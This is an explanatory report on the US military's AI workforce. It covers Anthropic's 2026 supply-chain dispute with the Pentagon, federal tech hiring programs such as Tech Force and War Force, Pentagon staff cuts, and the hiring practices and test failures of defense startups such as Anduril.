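In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was willing to keep doing military work but insisted on limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree.

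Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Both sides have serious arguments. A military can't easily plan an operation around software whose supplier may object to it, and voters never chose Anthropic to decide which lawful operations go ahead. But "lawful" may allow more than people expect. Legal experts told Fortune that the government can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. A company that accepts "any lawful use" accepts that too, unless its contract has some other protection.

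Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in Northern California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Lin's order blocked the wider campaign, which included telling military contractors to end even unrelated business with Anthropic.

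On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case, upholding Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

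That request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, which is a small sample. For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, so Anthropic has lost the chance to supply it even for uses other than the two it chose to limit.

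### How employees responded

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in its dispute with the Pentagon. By February 27, over 300 people at Google and over 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their own companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms (Silberling, *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic's Pentagon stand in open letter*, 2026). Two days later, *Tech Workers Draw a Line* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) put the total at more than 450. Over 100 Google workers also wrote to Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior AI leaders (Fortune, 2026). In March, employees of both companies backed Anthropic's legal case (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

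Their own companies signed with the Pentagon anyway. At least one senior employee resigned over OpenAI's agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic," and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google then agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Almost 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), but Google's management didn't back down.

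A thousand people is well under 1% of Google's workforce, but the rest didn't necessarily approve. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Fortune that many staff hadn't heard of the deal or the letter. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said protest had become harder because layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position, companies hoped AI might replace some engineers, and Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Google also had a better excuse this time, since several competitors had accepted similar terms and the one that refused had been punished for it.

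The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many engineers object. It also leaves out anyone who quietly asked for a different project, turned down a job or decided that protesting wasn't worth the risk.

### What these filters do to the workforce

If people with doubts stay away, a military AI team may contain fewer people who will question what it is building. Suppose one in four engineers would object to a dangerous plan. A team of eight picked at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one objector. If enough objectors stayed away to reduce the share to one in 20, the chance would fall to 34%. These shares are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows that a small team can easily end up with no dissenters.

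The worry is most convincing for decisions about purpose, such as whether software should choose targets without a person's approval. It is weaker for ordinary faults, because an engineer who opposes all military work is no better than others at noticing that a model confuses tractors with missile launchers. Someone who believes in the mission may look harder for such mistakes, because soldiers they care about will rely on the result.

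People who choose defense work may also understand its dangers better. In RAND's survey, almost 20% of software engineers in the defense industry had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% in Silicon Valley. A former artillery officer knows that a tired crew will skip a warning that appears 40 times a night, which even a skilled engineer who has never met a soldier might not think of. In the CSET survey, people who had worked on Pentagon-funded projects were more positive about them, but either the experience changed their minds or people with favorable views were more likely to take the jobs.

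People committed to the military's mission can still have ethical doubts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, was sympathetic to Anthropic's limits during the 2026 dispute, Bloomberg Government reported. He argued that no language model in its current form should be considered for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The military takes his view seriously partly because nobody can dismiss him as hostile to it. An engineer with the same background might be better placed to stop a bad design than a group of outsiders petitioning against it.

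But military culture could also discourage people from speaking up. In *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, Voss and Ryseff (2022) analyzed official documents for RAND and found that the two differed most on sense of duty. They also differed widely on hierarchy, which the Pentagon emphasized much more. An engineer might report a fault out of duty, then drop it out of respect for rank when a colonel says the schedule can't move. Official documents show what organizations want their members to value, but people may behave quite differently at work.

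Clearance checks add another bias by favoring people who follow rules and lead uncomplicated lives. That could help with tasks that require care, such as recording test results or protecting data. It might hurt when the rule is the problem, for example if a test plan covers only good weather and someone has to insist on testing in fog.

Heavily vetted insiders can also lose touch with how their work looks to outsiders. The National Security Agency's first chief risk officer, appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, described a divide between the agency's internal views and those of the technology sector (CNAS (2026)). Many people with clearances had handled the agency's surveillance programs before the leaks, yet the agency still lost a great deal of trust when the public reacted to them. This example rests on one person's account of one agency.

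The way companies divide the work may make this worse. Some engineers who train general-purpose models at Google or OpenAI have strong doubts about military use, but without clearances they can't see what happens on classified networks. The DeepMind researcher described colleagues' fear that the military would use their systems in dangerous ways they couldn't see or verify. The engineers who can see those uses have passed through both filters, so if the filters do remove doubters, the people most likely to object know the least about how the military uses the models.

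There is almost no direct evidence for any of this. RAND came closest to comparing the two groups. Its sampling plan, published by omb.report, called for choosing some defense engineers by job title and clearance status. But RAND asked about attitudes, and an engineer who dislikes autonomous weapons may still stay silent in a meeting. A better study would give cleared defense engineers and similar commercial engineers the same flawed test report, with a deadline and an impatient manager, and record how many in each group found the flaw and refused to sign.

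## Have government hiring programs closed the gap?

Government hiring programs have replaced only a small part of the technical staff the Pentagon has lost since the end of 2024. Tech Force, the largest program, had put about 500 engineers to work across the government by mid-November 2026. The Pentagon alone had lost about 7,600 information technology employees. Even if all 500 had gone to the Pentagon, they would have replaced about one in 15 of the employees it lost.

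The programs have done more to raise pay, at least for young engineers. Tech Force hires some recent graduates at GS-14, a grade that civil servants normally reach in mid-career. Experienced engineers gain much less, because the federal pay ceiling still applies to them.

### Ways to pay more or hire faster

The Pentagon can use several exceptions to the ordinary civil service rules, and each solves a different problem.

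| Tool | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Special salary rates | Raise pay in occupations that agencies struggle to fill | The federal pay ceiling |
| Cyber Excepted Service | Lets designated cyber offices hire outside the usual competition and pay more for scarce skills | AI jobs in other offices |
| Acquisition demonstration project | Gives many civilians who develop and buy systems broad pay bands, with raises tied to their contribution | The federal pay ceiling |
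| Direct hire | Lets managers skip the formal ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans | Salaries and clearances |
| Schedule A(r) | Speeds up hiring for fellowships and similar jobs of up to four years | Clearances and agency budgets |
| Reserve commissions | Let technology executives serve part-time as officers and keep their jobs | The number of full-time engineers |

Special salary rates help most in the lower and middle grades, where salaries are well below the pay ceiling. An employee gets the special rate or the ordinary salary plus locality pay, whichever is higher. In the broad bands, a high starting salary can leave little room to advance. USAJOBS lists "None" as the promotion potential for the Mission Engineer job.

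Managers can ask for exceptions to the pay scale, but the work of getting one limits how many people benefit, according to *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government* (Raff, 2018). Raff, who worked at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at the time, doubted that the government would fix its pay problem soon and advised managers to train the staff they had.

Faster hiring doesn't help much if the clearance still takes as long as before. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal think tank. Schedule A(r) shortens this by removing steps such as rating and ranking every applicant. Top Secret clearances took an average of 205 days across the government in late 2025. If Schedule A(r) cut hiring from 100 days to 30, a recruit who then waited 205 days for a clearance would have access after 235 days instead of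 305, a reduction of only 23%.

The Army's reserve commissions are meant to bring in advice more than labor. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, including some from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. Three more joined a year later, according to *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (Sampson, 2026).

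Critics object that these officers advise a customer of their own companies. The Army has replied that the officers are not allowed to work on projects that could profit them or their employers, or to pass information to their employers. These rules should stop a Palantir executive from helping to choose between Palantir and a competitor. But an officer who sincerely advises the Army to rely more on data platforms still helps every company that sells them, and that kind of influence is harder to prevent.

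### Tech Force's first year

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched Tech Force on December 15, 2025. It aimed to hire 1,000 people for two-year jobs across the government by the end of March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*. OPM tests and interviews applicants, then gives agencies a shared list of those who passed. The agencies pay the salaries and choose whom to hire.

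| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-April | OPM had offered agencies 717 candidates |
| May 27 | Agencies had hired up to 200 people, and about 10 had started |
| June 2 | 911 candidates were available to hire |
| June | About 60 people had started |
| November 17 | About 500 people had started |

The April total comes from three lists described in FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In late May the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, set a goal of 300 to 500 workers by the end of summer (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). The program had reached 500 by November, when OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said it was "going really well" and a spokesperson said it would still reach 1,000 (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

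Between June and November, about 90 people started each month. At that rate, the program would reach 1,000 people in spring 2027, more than a year late. But 500 is still a lot for a program of this kind. According to LawAI, the Biden administration's AI hiring campaign brought in about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for young technologists, had 70 people in its 2024 class.

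### What caused the delay?

OPM had 911 candidates ready to hire in early June, but only a few dozen had begun work, so a shortage of applicants can't explain the slow start. Pay probably helped attract the candidates, since most Tech Force jobs offer well over $100,000, compared with the $86,000 starting salary for Digital Corps fellows in Washington.

The high grade may cause trouble inside the teams, though. Someone familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience and skills typical of a GS-14 (*Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026). In Washington, a new graduate at that grade earns at least $10,000 more than a colleague at the top of the GS-12 scale, who may have to teach the graduate the job. But Eric Sidle, the chief information officer of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, called the candidates he had seen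 "impressive."

Fewer than one in ten of the people hired by late May had started work, and security checks account for some of the delay. Tech Force recruits go through the normal clearance process, and Kupor said agencies had promised to move quickly. But Sidle's department, which does little classified work, was only just reaching the background checks in May because it had first needed to overhaul its hiring process. For its recruits, most of the delay up to then had come before the checks began.

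Agencies wanted the engineers but were often slow to hire them. Sidle said he would take 50 to 100 if he could. Yet in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) had to urge agency heads to use OPM's lists before advertising similar jobs themselves. He named five things that could delay selection, only one of which concerns security: finding interviewers, classifying the job, confirming the money, starting the security check and having enough staff to bring in new employees.

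Some of the confusion was about hiring rules. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel officials were unsure whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal workers. They didn't have to, but veterans' preference does apply. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

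Earlier programs had similar problems. In the ten years before the government ended the Presidential Management Fellows program in 2025, about half of its finalists never got a federal job. OPM chose the finalists, but agencies had to pay for them, including an $8,000 fee for each one. Shared lists have worked better elsewhere. FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* reports that OPM and seven agencies hired roughly 5,000 people during the Biden administration's infrastructure program, in a campaign that relied heavily on shared lists. It still calls the method's overall record uneven.

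The evidence suggests that the early delay came mainly from the agencies' limited money and staff for hiring, and partly from security checks. Nobody has published how long each step took, so we can't say more exactly how much each cause contributed. Clearances probably matter more at the Pentagon than at HUD.

### War Force

The Pentagon got its own version of Tech Force, called War Force, on June 30, 2026. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) described it as a group of young recruits serving for two years. Its engineers are supposed to work directly with military units, installing AI models, connecting data systems and building software. Applicants must be US citizens who can get a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

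Neither OPM nor the Pentagon appears to have published how many War Force engineers are at work. War Force is part of Tech Force, so the 500 people counted in November presumably include any who have started. The Pentagon's share must be less than 500, because other agencies have hired from the same lists.

The War Force campaign's goal is vague. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to recruit hundreds of engineers, but OPM's official announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, promised only a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants." If 300 such applicants apply and the Pentagon hires 40, the campaign will have met its official goal but done little for the workforce.

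It may also be too early to judge. The Pentagon planned to interview candidates in late July and August. An engineer selected on September 1 who waited 205 days for a Top Secret clearance would get it around March 25, 2027. The engineer could start unclassified work earlier, but a unit that needs help on a secret network would have to wait until the clearance came through.

### How many people the Pentagon lost

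While OPM was recruiting these engineers, the Pentagon was shrinking. Its civilian workforce fell about 10%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). In that time, 116,089 people left and 32,330 joined, or about 3.6 departures for every hire. Another GAO report has higher totals because it includes employees in nonpay status, such as those on unpaid leave, but it shows a similar decline, from 793,155 to 714,780.

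The Pentagon encouraged most of this. It approved about 53,200 applications for deferred resignation, which let people stop working in 2025 but collect their salary for several more months. It also froze civilian hiring, with exceptions for some jobs, and hired about 64% fewer civilians in 2025 than in an average year. The freeze was still in effect in January 2026, a month after Tech Force launched.

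Terrill cited GAO data showing that the Pentagon lost 24,366 "technical" employees by the end of September 2025 and another 2,787 by the end of December. In federal statistics, "technical" normally covers support jobs such as medical and accounting technicians, while engineers count as "professional" staff, so the total of 27,153 is not a count of engineers. The loss of 7,600 information technology employees is a better guide to the loss of AI workers, though many of them probably ran networks or help desks instead of working on AI.

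A clearance protected some people from the cuts. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, dismissed none of its newer employees on probation because the Pentagon had exempted those with high-level clearances, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). The exemption makes sense, since replacing them would have meant another long wait. But it covered only dismissals, so a cleared engineer could still apply to resign with months of pay.

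Federal law requires the defense secretary to analyze how a planned cut in civilian jobs would affect seven areas, including workload, readiness and the military's lethality. GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully analyzed and documented the effects of the deferred resignations before building some of the cuts into its 2026 budget. The instructions for the first round of resignations didn't mention the legal requirement. Officials also had poor data. About 550 Army employees who had supposedly applied to resign said they hadn't, and officials thought the system might have counted questions and out-of-office replies as applications.

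The Pentagon also had no plan to study what had gone right or wrong with the cuts, though it accepted GAO's recommendation to make one. Of the 12 defense organizations GAO interviewed, eight reported measurable benefits from the cuts and nine reported problems, including strained staff and lost knowledge. GAO did not interview the Chief Digital and AI Office, so the audit can't show how the cuts affected military AI.

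The cuts also made it harder to hire replacements. The Defense Logistics Agency told GAO that it had lost human resources staff while carrying out several other changes. An agency in that position may want to hire a Tech Force engineer but have no one free to process the paperwork.

### The AI office and Advana

The Chief Digital and AI Office lost many of its leaders in spring 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported the departures of the heads of mission analytics and of acquisitions, the leader of a series of command-and-control experiments, and the director of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists within the office. Her team left with her. Those resignations led the service to close, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

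One official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis" and that some staff had left through the government's reduction programs and others by choice. Another defense official replied that the office was continuing its mission, and that the departures showed how many opportunities its people had in the private sector. If so, that is the problem higher pay is supposed to solve. It is not known how many left for better-paid jobs.

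Raff warned in 2018 that group departures like these may follow when an AI leader moves on without a prepared successor. Staff may go with the leader or accept better offers elsewhere, leaving what he called an "AI Vacuum." He was writing about promotions, but a resignation could easily have the same effect.

Advana, a data platform the AI office managed, is the clearest example of how losing people can affect a product. The Pentagon started it in 2021 to track spending, and by 2023 more than 72,000 people were using it for work such as logistics and war planning. It combines data from across the military, which makes it important for AI tools. The system couldn't keep up with demand, so in June 2024 the office paused new development to strengthen it. Officials then planned a ten-year contract worth up to $15 billion to bring in more companies.

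The office lost two of the platform's top architects and many supporting staff in 2025, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*. One official said that staff turnover was close to 60% and that contractor staff had been cut by 80%. The office repeatedly delayed the upgrades, and the Pentagon paused the $15 billion contract that July. Officials said some commands had begun keeping data to themselves again, and worried that requests would go back to phone calls and emails.

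A few people mattered so much because they knew which office held which data, what the data meant and how to get software through security review, all of which a new contractor would have to learn. Adding a single data source to help train an AI system could take months of checks. One official said, "Literally, there's no one else to do it."

The cuts don't explain all of Advana's trouble. The platform was already overloaded, and its managers had paused development seven months before the new administration took office. The account also relies heavily on anonymous officials. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded," and a person familiar with the contracts said contractor staff fell because of normal changes between contracts. Most likely, the Pentagon lost key staff during a difficult upgrade, which turned a planned pause into a much longer delay. Nobody reported that the delay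 led to a dangerous error.

### What two-year jobs can and can't do

Two-year jobs attract people who would never choose a civil service career. An engineer who eventually wants to work at a commercial AI company may accept lower pay for two years in return for unusual work. Such recruits would help the government, since only about 7% of its employees are under 30. According to TechInformed, the program is based on the belief that two years is long enough to finish a real system and short enough to limit what an engineer gives up.

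That bet is weaker for classified work. Suppose an engineer on a 24-month term spends 205 days waiting for a Top Secret clearance, then three months learning the classified system and the last two months handing it over. About 12 months remain for productive classified work. If the Pentagon extends the term to four years, as the rules allow, about 36 months remain, three times as many. An interim clearance, which LawAI recommends agencies use more often, would also help.

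Short terms make maintenance especially difficult. A model that finds vehicles in drone video may start to fail when the military buys a new camera or the enemy changes its camouflage. The engineer who trained it might recognize the problem in an afternoon, but a successor could need weeks to learn which images were in the training data. Many Tech Force recruits work in separate teams instead of joining existing ones. If all eight members of such a team start in the same month, they may all leave at the same time two years later.

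Agencies could reduce this risk by staggering start dates and pairing each recruit with a permanent employee. They could also try to keep the best people. LawAI suggests that the president let those who complete the program move into permanent jobs without competing against the public. The US Digital Corps was designed to lead to permanent jobs, but Tech Force's organizers don't necessarily expect people to stay.

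Conflicts of interest involving future employers are another concern. About 40 companies are helping with the program, and Palantir and OpenAI were among the early partners. Some companies are also lending managers, who take unpaid leave and may keep their unvested shares. The Justice Department approved this arrangement in March 2026, but it has worried ethics experts. Critics quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) asked what would happen when people returned to their companies after seeing sensitive government data. Kupor replied that OPM had dealt with the conflicts and didn't expect them to hinder recruiting, which doesn't quite answer the critics' question.

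Conflict-of-interest law bars federal employees from taking part in decisions that would affect their own finances, so a manager with Palantir shares shouldn't help award a contract to Palantir. The law also covers employees who are negotiating for a job with a company their decisions would affect. It does much less about a 25-year-old who hopes a partner company will hire them next year and is therefore reluctant to write a harsh review of its software. Permanent employees can have the same hope, but someone whose job ends on a fixed date has more reason to act on it.

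### Could AI coding tools reduce the need for engineers?

If AI tools let each engineer produce more software, the Pentagon might need fewer people with clearances, but no published defense study seems to have measured this. The closest evidence is about paperwork: the Defense Logistics Agency told GAO that automating personnel work had cut manual tasks by 30%. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his plans, which included more automation, would reduce the number of civilian jobs. Fifteen months later, his department was advertising for engineers to put AI to use.

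The savings would depend on how much of the job is writing code. If a cleared engineer spends 40% of the week on it and a tool halves that time, a team of eight could do the work of ten. The tool would first have to run on the classified network. It would do little to shorten the months of security review that slowed Advana, and engineers would still need to know what the data mean. Making code easier to write could increase the demand for cleared engineers, because soldiers who build their own tools on platforms such as Maven still need someone to check those tools.

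## How do defense startups hire, and does it change how carefully they build?

Anduril's workforce has more than tripled since the end of 2023, and more than half of its workers in March 2026 had joined in the previous 18 months. Reporters have documented crashes, injuries and security flaws at Anduril and other defense startups, but nobody has shown that startups fail more often than large contractors on comparable work. None of the published accounts traces an incident to pay or hiring. In the closest case, investigators reportedly said that schedule pressure may have contributed to a hand burn at a rocket factory.

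### Hiring at speed

Anduril had over 3,500 employees in September 2024, nearly 46% more than at the end of 2023, according to Mathews (2024). By March 2026 it had more than 7,500, as WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* reported. Later estimates differ. Harrison (2026), a venture investor, listed 7,651 employees in October, but Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anduril Industries have?* estimated 10,820 in June. Revelio's figure for 2023 is also higher than Anduril's own numbers imply, so Revelio may count people the company doesn't. Shield AI, which makes drones and the software that flies them, had 1,200 employees in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

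Some of these people join when a startup buys their company. Anduril's purchase of ExoAnalytic Solutions was set to add about 130 employees to a space team of about 120, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anduril To Double Size of Space Unit With Defense Acquisition* (2026). Anduril also bought the makers of its Altius drone and rocket motors, and Shield AI bought the maker of its V-BAT drone. An acquired team may understand a product's hazards better than the new owner does.

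Neither Anduril nor Shield AI publishes a breakdown of where its recruits come from, and there seem to be no public figures on how many come from large contractors. Individual careers show a range of backgrounds. At Anduril, a former Uber executive took charge of the drone and rocket motor businesses, a former Tesla manager runs manufacturing, and a retired Army lieutenant general led the rocket factory. An engineer profiled by Colossus had worked on genome sequencing and then on Tesla's car doors and sensors. Shield AI's new head of V-BAT spent 21 years in the Air Force, partly as a test pilot, and then ten years at aerospace startups.

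Experience from other industries can help a company build quickly, but it doesn't always prepare it for the dangers of weapons. A former employee of the rocket factory told WIRED, "Tesla doesn't kill everybody on the assembly line if it has a bad day."

Revelio counted 3,137 active job postings at Anduril in 2026, up 69% from 2025. There is no reliable public count of how many require a clearance. Many of the new jobs are in factories, where the need for a clearance depends on the product. Anduril's Ohio plant, Arsenal-1, had more than 300 employees by October 2026, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). The company expects to hire 4,000 there by 2035. One of the first four products planned for the plant is classified. To find technicians, Anduril has talked to local colleges about changing their courses and spoken to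 high school students.

Anduril's best-known recruiting method is the AI Grand Prix, a drone race without human pilots. Contestants write software that flies identical drones built by another startup, Neros. The AI Grand Prix website advertises a $500,000 prize pool and a job at Anduril. According to Built In, the job goes to the top scorer or to one member of the top team, and a winner who isn't eligible to work there gets $10,000 instead. Russian citizens can't enter. Semafor's *Anduril launches new drone racing competition* (2026) reported that Chinese winners can't take the job, for national security reasons.

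A contest for one job fills only one of 3,137 vacancies, so its main value is probably publicity. It does test whether a person's code works on a real aircraft, which a résumé can't show. But it rewards the fastest flight around a course, and a contestant whose aircraft crashes loses only the race. An employer that also wanted to hire for caution could give contestants a log from a crashed drone and ask them to find the cause.

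### Who pays for another month of tests?

Most defense contractors bid for a project and receive government money to develop it. Anduril promised to develop products first and sell them afterward (Albergotti, 2025, *Anduril CEO*). A board observer told WIRED that the company's annual research spending was on the order of Lockheed Martin's $2 billion, close to Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. Investors cover the shortfall. Anduril expected to lose about $1 billion in 2026 and make no profit until 2030, according to Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*.

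Large contractors often work under cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses their allowable costs and adds a fee. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, argues that this rewards waste, because "every dollar you spend is a dollar of revenue" (quoted in Faster Than Normal's *The Sword in the Stone*). Overspending does raise revenue, but it may not raise profit, because federal law forbids a fee that rises automatically as a percentage of actual costs. The contractor still has little reason to save money, and the overrun keeps its staff employed.

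Suppose a company could spend $2 million on another month of testing. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would normally pay, and the company's fee would stay the same. Under a fixed-price contract, the money would come out of the company's profit. If the tests had a 20% chance of finding a fault that would cost $15 million after delivery, they would save $3 million on average and be worth doing. But if the company would bear only $6 million of that cost, and the military would bear the rest in lost drones and delayed missions, the tests would save the company only $1.2 million on average. That is less than they cost, so the company would have a financial reason to skip them.

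How employees are paid can strengthen or weaken these incentives. The table shows what each arrangement would predict, not what anyone has measured.

| | Self-funded product, fixed price, staff with equity | Cost-plus contract, staff mostly on salary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Strong reward, because the company earns little until it sells something | Weak reward, unless the contract pays a bonus for early delivery |
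| Candor about failure | Risky before a sale or a funding round, but useful if it prevents a costlier failure later | Little personal cost for most engineers, but managers may fear cancellation |
| Spending on tests | Limited by investors' money and expected savings | Limited mainly by what the government will approve |

In October 2026, Anduril let current and former staff sell shares at $94.80 each. The offer valued the company at about $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Someone selling 2,000 shares would have received $189,600, compared with about $128,500 at the May valuation, assuming the same number of shares overall. The sale gave employees an unusually direct stake in Anduril's reputation, because a public scandal that month might have changed the price, though reporting a fault to a manager wouldn't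 have. Employees who sold then had less reason to stay quiet, because they had less to lose.

The two business models are also less distinct than startups suggest. Shield AI asked the Pentagon for $500 million to help develop its X-BAT, a larger drone designed to fly alongside fighter jets. Anduril received $43.7 million from the Pentagon for its rocket factory in October 2025, in addition to an earlier grant. Large contractors already do plenty of fixed-price work, and the April 2026 executive order should increase it.

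### A network with its security features off

Anduril, working with Palantir and others, said it had a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) network running in a battlefield test only eight weeks after winning the contract, according to Reuters reporting carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). NGC2 lets commanders share data and run AI programs, and it relies on Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors and weapons.

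In a memo signed on September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote that the prototype exhibited "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance," as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The memo called for treating the network as a "very high risk." Particle.news' summary, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, lists some of the problems: any authorized user could see all the data, and the system kept no log of what users did.

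Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, according to Stone (2025). The Army said it had mitigated the risks. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the team had since "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had," which the first prototype lacked (Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025)). His explanation supports the memo's description of the version Chiulli reviewed. A prototype without access controls may be harmless in a closed test, but it would be dangerous with real plans and adversaries. The review worked as it should, because a reviewer outside the company noticed the problem before the Army fielded the network widely.

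Anduril kept the project after the episode. The Army had Anduril and Lockheed Martin develop competing versions for nearly a year and chose Anduril's in June 2026. At a large desert test in July, the hardware did so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, but Army leaders still called the test a success. In October, Anduril won a five-year Army contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The award shows that the Army trusts Anduril, but it doesn't show how secure the network has become.

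### Drone boats that stopped and collided

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice. The boats rejected their instructions, went idle and drifted near other vessels, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day towing them ashore. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected and checked the software settings immediately. They also complained of safety violations and of bad guidance from Anduril.

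The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril said the problem came from a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. Anduril argued that large exercises are the right place to find such faults because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. That is a reasonable defense of the software failure, but it doesn't answer the complaint about guidance, since sailors can only test an unreliable system safely if the company tells them what it might do.

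The Journal described two more failures from August 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Luckey replied that the fire had covered 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). If both figures are right, the site would cover 11 million acres, more than a sixth of Oregon. Evidence that the company had expected a fire and had crews ready to put it out would be a better defense.

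Two other companies' boats collided in July 2025 during a Navy test off California. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. Saronic built the stalled boat and BlackSea Technologies built the other, according to DroneXL (2025). Weeks earlier, a support boat capsized during another test and threw its captain into the water.

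Startups are not to blame for all of this. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) reports that human error contributed to the accidents along with software. Reuters reported that the Pentagon also paused a contract for autonomy software with L3Harris, a large contractor. A collision is weak evidence about how any one organization hires when one company builds the boat, another writes the software and the Navy runs the test.

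### Crashes in Florida and trouble in Ukraine

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Anduril Altius drone over Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test soon afterward, according to an Air Force summary that Reuters obtained for *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril called such failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. It said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not determine the failure rate.

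The Pentagon kept buying Altius drones despite the crashes, announcing another purchase worth up to $50 million on the same day as the Air Force demonstration. Officials may have known about many successful flights, or one part of the Pentagon may have been buying before another had finished testing.

Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drones failed in combat in Ukraine. The company sent about 40 of them early in the war. According to a person with direct knowledge, it had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flights. Anduril responded that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. It redesigned the drone with feedback from Ukrainians and delivered the new Ghost X in December 2023. The company says 13 Army units later flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year.

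Anduril did learn from the failure, but the first users suffered the consequences. No test range in 2022 could fully reproduce Russian jamming, so some failures were probably unavoidable. Anduril could still have told soldiers which conditions the drone hadn't been tested in. Reuters found a gap between Anduril's claims of battle readiness and how some of its drones performed, and more careful claims could have narrowed that gap without slowing development.

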